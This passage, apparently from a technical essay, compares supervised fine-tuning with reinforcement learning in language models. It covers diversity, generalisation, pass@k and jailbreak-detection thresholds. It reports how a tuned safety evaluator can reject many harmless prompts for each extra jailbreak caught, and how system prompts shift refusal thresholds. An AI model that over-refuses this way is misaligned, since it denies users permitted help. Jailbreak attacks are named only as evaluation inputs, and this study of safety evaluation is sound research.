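Both versions went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but with different data. Olmo 3 Think was trained on long written reasoning from only two models, while Instruct was trained on a broader set of sources. DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, particularly on summaries and reasoning about code. Karouzos and colleagues explain that SFT had already removed most of the variety from Think, so DPO had little left to remove. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased Think's variety.

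Some of the decline in variety is harmless, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. On MBPP, a programming test, only 38% of the decline remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. On IFEval, 83% remained, so most of the variety lost in tuning was among correct answers.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which gave Olmo 3 checkpoints choices between risky options, also points to SFT and suggests that its first stage may be the main source of the difference between Think and Instruct.

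These results limit what any series of checkpoints can prove. Comparing checkpoints measures what each stage added after the stages before it, with the particular data the developers used. If the team in the invented example had applied RLHF directly to the base model, the gain might have been much larger than 2 points, because RLHF would also have taught the model to give a verdict, which it had already learned from SFT. But a developer who wants to know whether SFT alone would have been enough needs the 2-point figure.

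### Imitation and reinforcement on unfamiliar inputs

Each new training stage usually changes the data as well as the algorithm, which makes it hard to tell which one caused any improvement. A better test of the algorithm trains two copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the other with reinforcement learning, then compares how they handle inputs unlike those prompts.

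*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Kirk and colleagues, is the best-known test of RLHF itself. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, cite it as evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT. Karouzos and colleagues cite its other main finding, that RLHF made output less varied, both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. The study is the most direct support for premise 3, but it concerns new inputs, not ill-defined problems in general. On a problem with many good answers, the loss of variety may matter more than the better generalisation.

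*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) makes the broader claim in its title. One of its tasks was a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. The researchers then tested the models with different values for those cards. Models trained only with SFT did well under the original rule but often failed under the new one, while models that had reinforcement learning after SFT did better under the new rule. A program can check every answer in this game, so the result concerns RLVR, not human feedback.

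*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the SFT part and got the same failure. It also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models learned the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then received instructions to use numbers instead. In nearly every case, accuracy under changed instructions rose briefly during training and then fell almost to zero.

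To find out why, Lin and colleagues gave the models the new instructions but scored them by the old rules. The models did about as well as on the original puzzles. They could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the instructions, which had been identical throughout training. When the researchers replaced the four commands with different random words in each training example, the SFT models learned to read the instructions and did much better with unfamiliar commands.

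Varied instructions did not prepare the models for harder puzzles, such as a larger grid with two boxes, so Lin and colleagues also added written reasoning to the training examples. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests.

One weakness of the reply is that the written reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions. Their experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on a skill that works on harder problems, but not that SFT could have produced the skill without reinforcement learning somewhere in the process. Both papers also used well-defined puzzles, so their results are better evidence about new problems than about ill-defined ones.

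Reinforcement learning can overfit too. When Huang and colleagues trained GuardAdvisor on harmless prompts that resembled its SFT data, it earned an almost perfect reward during training but got worse at recognising harmless prompts in the test. To correct this, they had to add harmless prompts from other sources.

### Learning to judge what is safe

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, ran one of the fairest comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning on safety. They gave a small instruction-tuned Qwen model a short round of SFT, then trained copies of it further with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and about the same amount of computation. An automatic harm detector provided the reward for harmful requests, and a ready-made preference model provided the reward for harmless ones.

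Reinforcement learning with written reasoning gave the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. When an attacking model repeatedly reworded a harmful request, 94% of this model's properly formatted answers were safe, compared with 73% for the SFT model. Kim and colleagues also trained a version with reinforcement learning but no written reasoning, which they labelled RLHF although no person had judged its answers. This version also did better than SFT with reasoning on average over four attacks, but SFT with reasoning was safer against one attack, which adds a specially computed string of characters to the request.

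Other results suggest the choice of data matters more than the choice of algorithm. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on several safety datasets and tested it on harmful requests. On both tests in the table, higher scores mean safer answers or more refusals.

| Further training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 |
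| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1's prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Moving from the worst SFT dataset to the best raised the AttaQ score by 0.39. Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts raised it by only 0.02, and the AIR-Bench score by 0.07. A study that compared reinforcement learning with SFT on SafeChain would have found a large advantage for reinforcement learning and wrongly credited the training method instead of the data.

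Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning also protects reasoning better than SFT does. Their results for the 7-billion-parameter model fit this, but a second model, Qwen3-8B, lost about a point on GPQA after reinforcement learning and nothing after SFT on STAR-1.

These two studies measure how a model answers harmful requests, not whether it can evaluate prompts. Huang and colleagues tested a prompt evaluator, GuardAdvisor, with several mixtures of data. An AI judge supplied the reward by comparing GuardAdvisor's label and explanation with a reference answer.

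| Training | Harmless prompts correct | Harmful prompts correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.0% | 97.8% | 83.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with one new source of harmless prompts | 75.2% | 96.0% | 85.6% |
| The same with seven new sources | 87.5% | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| The same with balanced categories | 95.1% | 86.0% | 90.5% |

The first round of reinforcement learning raised the average by about 2 points. Changing the data but not the algorithm added almost 5 more. Since Huang and colleagues don't report an SFT version trained on the extra data, even the first 2 points may have come from the new prompts. The evaluator also missed more harmful prompts as it accepted more harmless ones, so part of the change may be a shift in its threshold.

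*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompt evaluator with and without reinforcement learning. Both versions reasoned in writing before they gave a verdict, and the reward depended on whether the verdict matched the label. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, reinforcement learning raised the F1 score for spotting harmful prompts from 0.668 to 0.728. On two other sets of prompts, the gains were 0.006 and 0.030.

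Zheng and colleagues then tested RSafe on a dataset they had left out of its training. RSafe scored 0.772 overall, the same as Llama Guard, an evaluator that Meta trained with SFT. It did better than Llama Guard on prompts designed to deceive (0.668 against 0.609), but the two evaluators differ in underlying model and training data as well as in algorithm. When the researchers put the new dataset's categories of harm in the prompt, RSafe's overall score rose to 0.823 without further training.

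All four studies suggest that some form of reinforcement learning can improve safety judgements or safe behaviour. However, people did not judge the model's answers during training in any of them, and any influence from human preferences came through ready-made reward models. The evidence that human feedback in particular improves a prompt evaluator's judgement is therefore very weak.

### When training carries over

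Alignment training sometimes affects behaviour in situations very different from those in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that placed the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits.

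The improvement here seems to have come from the content of the training, especially examples that explained how to think about a dilemma. The advice and the documents did not require people to compare answers, so this success is not evidence for RLHF. However, in December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of an Anthropic research team, that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

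Leading models have become much better at some unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz collected, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup. These scores come from finished models, so we can't tell from them whether pretraining, RLVR, human feedback or practice on similar puzzles was responsible for the improvement. The setup also affects the scores. GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 points, reaching 100%, when the same model used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

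## Is it new reasoning, or easier access to abilities the base model had?

GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup, without any further training. This is an example of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has through prompting, sampling or light training. RLHF might raise scores in much the same way. If so, the base model can already reason its way to the right answers, and tuning only makes it do so more often or in a form that graders recognise.

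### What the training objective allows

One argument for this view comes from the mathematics of RLHF. Its objective, expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

To find an answer's new probability, we multiply its old one by exp(reward/β) and divide by $Z(x)$, the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Take any model $\pi$, write out its KL divergence from $\pi^*$, and rearrange:

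$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The left side is the objective for one prompt. The first term on the right is the same for every $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ match, so only $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

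Here is an example with three possible answers and β at 0.5:

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 7.4 | 2.14 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

Answer C has the highest reward and becomes 16 times as likely as before, but B is still the most common answer because it started with a much higher probability. If C had started with a probability of zero, it would have stayed there whatever its reward. On this argument, RLHF only shifts probability among answers the model could already give.

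The argument proves less than it seems to. Language models give every token some probability, so no text starts at exactly zero, as Dymetman notes. Training can also shift these probabilities enormously. With β at 0.1, answer C would go from 1% to 99.9%. An answer that a model "could already give" may have been so unlikely before training that nobody would ever have seen it.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, but real training changes weights that all prompts share, so training on one problem can change the model's answers to another.

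Small changes can also compound over a long answer. Suppose a proof needs 20 good choices in a row, and the starting model makes each one with probability 0.5. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If practice on other problems raises each probability to 0.9, the model completes the proof 12% of the time. The starting model could already make each choice, but it almost never made all 20 in one attempt. We therefore need experiments to find out whether RLHF adds new reasoning.

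### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

Most of the experiments use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

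$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a large k roughly measures how many problems a model can solve at all. The two can rank models in opposite orders. For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance on every problem, and a tuned model solves 60% of the problems nine times in ten and never solves the rest. The tuned model has the higher pass@1, 54% against 5%, but as k grows its pass@k levels off at 60% while the base model's approaches 100%.

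| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The tuned model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve problems that the tuned model can't.

A large k also makes it easier to get a correct answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of getting the right one within 256 attempts. A careful study therefore has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

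### The case that tuning only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such a crossing in real models. They studied RLVR, not RLHF, and tested models before and after it on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The starting models were base models in mathematics, but those for the other two subjects had already had some tuning. The RLVR models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models generally caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RLVR version by about 9 points at k = 128.

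The following results are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 821 competition problems that the researchers left out of its training:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy nearly tripled, mostly in the first 150 steps. The loss of coverage came mainly afterwards and amounts to about 43 problems.

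Yue and colleagues also found that the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while the RLVR model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Lucky guesses don't explain much of the base model's success. When the researchers read its solutions to the 25 school problems it solved least often, they found at least one completely correct chain of thought for 24 of them.

They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones, an effect often called sharpening. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where RLVR raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

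The decline does not always occur. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the 821 problems, and models trained with three of them had a very slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. On MATH500, an easier test, most of the six algorithms raised pass@256.

The exact solution can't explain a decline in pass@k either. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the chance of success rises on every problem and pass@k can't fall. Actual training must therefore depart from the formula. Dymetman's explanation is that a real model can only approximate the ideal probabilities. When β is small, a model that is right 98% of the time but nearly always gives the same answer scores higher on the objective than one that is right 93% of the time and keeps the full range of correct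 answers.

A stronger penalty for drifting may not solve this problem. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the model can improve much only if the penalty is weak, and that a weak penalty pulls the model back only after the probability of the best answers has collapsed. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower.

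### The case that tuning can add something

Larger losses on some problems can mask gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by following individual problems through training. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model made eight attempts at each training problem. One success in eight suggests a chance of about 12.5% per attempt, which already makes pass@256 practically 100%. More practice on that problem can barely raise it, but can still narrow the range of answers the model gives. Most of the training went to problems of this kind.

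Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult tests. This undermines the argument that a fall in pass@256 shows the model gained no new ability. It doesn't prove that the new solutions were beyond the base model, since a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

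Another reply is to train for longer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for moving away from the starting model comes to dominate. To keep training going past that point, NVIDIA researchers developed Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which periodically makes the current model the new starting point. In the example with three answers, a second round from the new starting point would raise answer C from 16% to 64%.

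A single round with β at 0.25 has the same exact solution as those two rounds at 0.5, but the two methods seem to give different results in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this in RLHF itself and found that resetting the starting point worked better than lowering β, even when the schedule for lowering β should have led to the same result.

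According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL showed that longer training could expand what models can solve, but the gains shrank after thousands of steps and performance sometimes got worse.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports both effects in a single run, which applied RLVR directly to a trillion-parameter base model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets this as training first uncovering reasoning patterns that lay dormant after pretraining, then making the model use them more reliably. It calls pretraining a rigid upper bound. A plateau in one run is weak evidence for such a bound, and calling the patterns dormant assumes the point in dispute, because a pattern that never appeared in 1,024 attempts could just as well be called new.

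Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report the largest gains. They point out that with the usual algorithm, a model learns from differences in reward between its answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing when every answer is wrong. It therefore learns least from the hardest problems, where it would need new reasoning.

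Their remedy has three steps, which they repeated three times. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that edge, and then applied RLVR to problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three tests, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

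This training used the teacher's solutions, so it wasn't reinforcement learning alone. Some of the starting scores also look too low. Before training, Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500 on the first attempt, whereas another team, discussed below, measured 76% for the base version of Qwen3-8B on a test of the same name. A difference that large suggests that length limits or answer-format problems hid correct work. If so, some of the gain came from eliciting abilities the model already had. Cai and colleagues' count of rescued problems (226 of the 538 that the starting models never solved) is also uncertain, because the paper's percentages imply fewer unsolved problems for at least one model.

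Nearly all of these studies use small models and competition mathematics, so they can't show what the limit is for a leading model in late 2026, which has had far more training of every kind.

### What changes inside the model

Counting solved problems can't show what training changed, so some researchers have looked inside the models. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They followed the same features through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on a small, instruction-tuned Qwen model.

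Few features changed much. The ones that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as the breaks between steps and the marks around formulas, while some features for the content of the problem grew weaker. Artificially strengthening the layout features in the model before RLVR raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after RLVR (17.5%). This score counted only answers inside particular tags, and accuracy changed much less when the tags were ignored. A good part of the apparent gain in reasoning therefore came from presenting answers where the grading program could find them.

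Longer training had a larger effect, and after 2,000 further steps, accuracy ignoring the tags had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also took 29 school problems that a related model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. When given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the model without RLVR solved all 29, compared with about 24% on a single attempt.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 harder problems from the AIME to compare a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version trained with RLVR. The base model generated each solution, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers inserted the RLVR model's token.

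| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own favourite token wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model with the RLVR model's token wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| RLVR model | 19.3% |

The RLVR model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the combination recovered nine-tenths of the gain. One opening word accounted for a third of the gain, because the RLVR model begins nearly every solution with "Alright" and seems to reason in a particular way after it.

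The 4% doesn't prove that RLVR changes little, because the base model couldn't make those choices itself and simple rules couldn't imitate them. The RLVR model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at a fixed kind of place, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary words with no obvious link to checking or planning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RLVR may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, RLVR taught the model something about reasoning, even though the base model could write every individual step.

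With 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), the combination also did well, solving 67.5% of the problems, against 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the RLVR model. Its lead over the RLVR model is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the base model might be. It seems possible to separate the useful choices the model learns in RLVR training from the narrower range of answers that the same training produces.

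### Getting more from a base model without training it

If tuning mainly gives access to existing abilities, simpler methods should do so too. URIAL, a prompting method from 2023, puts a fixed introduction and a few sample conversations before the user's question, so that a base model continues the text as a helpful assistant would. Its developers reported that strong base models then came close to their tuned versions on ordinary requests. Prompting also helped in the 2022 InstructGPT results, where GPT-3 lost fewer comparisons with InstructGPT when its prompt included examples.

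The superficial alignment hypothesis is a general version of this claim. It became known through LIMA, a 2023 model fine-tuned on a small set of carefully chosen answers. According to the hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, RLHF could hardly improve reasoning.

Critics reply that the supporting evidence comes largely from people's ratings of chat answers, which depend heavily on style. They also point out that scores on mathematics and code keep improving as developers add fine-tuning data. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always describe an improvement after a little training as an ability the model already had.

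In one of the better tests, Yue and colleagues included a model fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k stayed clearly above the base model's at every k they tried. A change of style alone should not let a model solve more problems. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably answer that copying a stronger model's reasoning on a large scale isn't alignment in the intended sense, but this narrows the hypothesis to light training that mostly affects style.

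Changing how answers are sampled is another way to draw out abilities a base model already has. *Reasoning with Sampling*, by Karan and Du (2025), favours whole answers that are already probable under the base model. The method raises each answer's probability to a power and rescales the results to total 100%. With a power of 4, two answers that start at 60% and 40% end up at about 84% and 16%. The method needs extra computation but no reward or training, and Karan and Du reported results close to those of RLVR on MATH-500.

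When Zhang and colleagues tested it under a fixed limit on answer length, they found much smaller gains:

| Test and model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RLVR, depending on the model. On AIME, it was no better overall than taking the most probable token at each step. Part of the problem was that long answers more often ended in repetition or without a final answer. The most probable solution to a hard problem may also be wrong, and then sharpening makes the results worse. A reward from outside the model adds information about which answers are right that the base model's confidence doesn't contain.

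### How far the RLVR evidence carries over to RLHF

Except for the comparison of resets, the experiments in this debate concern RLVR, but there is a good case for applying their main lesson to RLHF. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) put the two methods into one mathematical framework and conclude that they differ mainly in what the reward means, not in how the algorithm works. Both therefore depend on the model producing something worth reinforcing. The exact solution also holds for either kind of reward.

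RLHF could have an advantage over RLVR because its rewards can distinguish between wrong answers. If a model gives eight wrong answers to a mathematics problem, RLVR scores them all 0, and the usual algorithm learns nothing from them. A reward model would still give them different scores, and might score an answer higher if it started soundly and slipped only at the end. Over many updates, a model could progress through partly good answers to a kind of answer that it had almost never given before. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot learned its backflip in roughly this way.

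But RLHF trains a model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, and a reward model learns what people prefer. Pan and colleagues consider RLHF well suited to qualities such as helpfulness but poorly suited to rigorous reasoning. The small gain from PPO in Hou and colleagues' experiment is consistent with that view. RLHF also usually begins after SFT has already brought out much of the base model's ability.

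The RLVR results make it unlikely that RLHF adds much new reasoning in mathematics and code. RLVR rewards correct answers directly and runs for longer than RLHF, yet most of its measured effect is greater reliability. The inference is much weaker for ill-defined problems, because nobody in this debate measured pass@k on them, and graded human judgements might matter most where no program can check an answer.

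### Why pass@k fails for jailbreak detection

Measuring pass@k for a prompt evaluator would not fill that gap, because any model that sometimes gives each verdict will look nearly perfect with enough samples. Suppose the evaluator ignores the prompt and answers "attack" or "harmless" by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one of 10 verdicts is correct is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Even an evaluator that is right only 10% of the time would reach 99.9% at k = 64.

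A user can run ten programs against the tests and keep the one that passes, but picking the correct verdict out of ten requires already knowing whether the prompt is an attack.

Taking the majority of many verdicts is more informative. Consider two base models that are both right 60% of the time on average. The first has a 60% chance of being right on every prompt, so the majority of 101 verdicts is correct about 98% of the time. The second is always right on 60% of the prompts and always wrong on the rest, so its majority verdict is still correct only 60% of the time. If tuning brought both models to 95% on a single verdict, the first would be giving the verdict it already gave most often, only more consistently, while the second would have changed its verdict on most of the prompts it used to get wrong.

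A researcher could also show the base model a few labelled prompts, as URIAL does with conversations, or compare the probabilities it gives to the two verdicts. These checks matter because an ability can depend on the role a model is playing, and a model may recognise a trick as an evaluator but miss it as an assistant. If examples or voting bring the base model level with the tuned one, the tuned model's lead came from easier access to abilities the base model already had. If they fail, new ability becomes more likely, although a better way of prompting might still draw it out of the base model.

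### Whether reliable access counts as better reasoning

One view is that easier access to existing abilities counts as better reasoning, because ability and reliability are not really separate. We wouldn't normally say that a student can do algebra if only one in 200 of their attempts is right. Reliability also matters in use, because someone who asks a chatbot a question sees one answer, and a prompt evaluator gives one verdict before the chatbot replies. Reasoning also consists largely of choosing the right step at the right moment, so a model that does this more often is reasoning better, even if it could have made each choice before.

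The claim about RLHF also concerns where an ability comes from. If the base model can already solve a problem, most of that ability comes from pretraining. Training that just makes a model more consistent will help on new problems only if the base model can sometimes solve them. A developer who mistakes this consistency for new reasoning may expect a tuned evaluator to catch kinds of attack that the base model could never detect.

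Both answers are defensible, but neither should count every gain in reliability as better reasoning. Du and colleagues' model scored higher largely because it put its answers in the right tags, which isn't reasoning on any definition. The choices that Zhang and colleagues transferred from one model to the other changed the course of the solution, and the conclusion depended on them. Under the definition used here, making such choices better is an improvement in reasoning even if the base model could already produce every step. Premise 4 can therefore be true without any new ability, but it still needs evidence that RLHF in particular improves the choice of steps on ill-defined problems, which experiments on RLVR can't provide.

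## Is it better detection, or a lower threshold for saying no?

A tuned model could catch more jailbreaks by choosing better steps, or by becoming more suspicious in general and rejecting more prompts of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two possibilities. It measures how well an observer can tell a signal from noise and, separately, how readily the observer reports a signal.

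### Hits, false alarms and d′

A prompt evaluator's hit rate is the share of jailbreaks it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts it rejects. Suppose the evaluator gives each prompt a suspicion score, such as the probability of the token "yes", and rejects every prompt above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For an evaluator that guesses, the curve is a diagonal line, and for a good one it bends towards the top left corner. The area under the curve is the chance that a random jailbreak scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

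Two numbers summarise a single point on the curve:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.95)$ is 1.645 and $z(0.05)$ is −1.645. d′ ("d prime") measures discrimination. If the scores of jailbreaks and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres, and a lower value means more rejections.

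Suppose a base model and its tuned version get these results:

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70% | 5% | 0.524 + 1.645 = 2.17 | +0.56 |
| Tuned | 95% | 30% | 1.645 + 0.524 = 2.17 | −0.56 |

Both models lie on the same curve, and tuning changed only the threshold, but a study that used only jailbreaks would report a gain of 25 points. We could get the tuned model's results from the base model by rejecting prompts at a lower probability of "yes". If tuning had instead raised the hit rate to 95% and left false alarms at 5%, d′ would have risen to 3.29, and the model would have become better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

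Accuracy can't show the difference either, because both models score 82.5% on a test with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a test of when to use a tool. Two small tuned models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples.

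With 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts, the tuned model's d′ is uncertain by about 0.5 in either direction, so a small study could easily miss a real change or report a false one. And if the two bell curves have different widths, d′ changes as the threshold moves along a single ROC curve. It is safer to record the scores and draw the whole curve.

### When jailbreaks are rare

Most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it. Suppose 1,000 of every million prompts are jailbreaks. The table shows how an evaluator with a d′ of 2.17 performs as its threshold rises.

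| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks among blocked prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 950 | 299,700 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 70% | 700 | 49,950 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 44% | about 440 | 9,990 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 18% | about 180 | 999 | 15% |

The first row is the tuned model and the second is the base model. The tuned model catches 250 more jailbreaks and blocks 249,750 more harmless prompts, or 999 for each extra catch. That trade-off could be reasonable if a single successful attack might help somebody make a weapon, but it would ruin an ordinary chatbot. Choosing a threshold means weighing missed jailbreaks against blocked harmless prompts, and a developer can do that without improving the model's reasoning. To catch 95% of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an evaluator would need a d′ of about 4.7, and even then about half the prompts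 it blocked would be harmless.

### What moves the threshold

Changing a model's instructions can be enough to lower its threshold for refusing. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 tuned models the same harmful and harmless requests under 72 different system prompts (instructions a developer places before a conversation). Some prompts told the model to prioritize refusing unsafe requests, and others told it to prioritize answering. The criterion, or threshold for refusing, was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models, averaging 0.30 compared with 0.55 under the answering prompts. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

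More detailed instructions also lowered the criterion, from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for prompts with guidance for doubtful cases. The kind of instruction had a small effect on average d′ (2.36 against 2.41), but the differences between models were far larger. If the base and tuned models get different instructions, their hit rates could therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with training.

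Gupta and Tanwisuth measured whether models refused requests, not whether they judged the requests harmful, and a model may recognise a harmful request without refusing it. They tested the three leading models in their sample on only 28 to 30 requests each.

Training can also shift the threshold alone. Dong and colleagues made models more likely to act by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity, then trained each original model to imitate its altered copy. This training shifted the threshold in four models with no significant change in discrimination. Supervised training on correct answers both improved discrimination and shifted the threshold. So a change in rejections after tuning could come from a change in discrimination, a shift in the threshold, or both.

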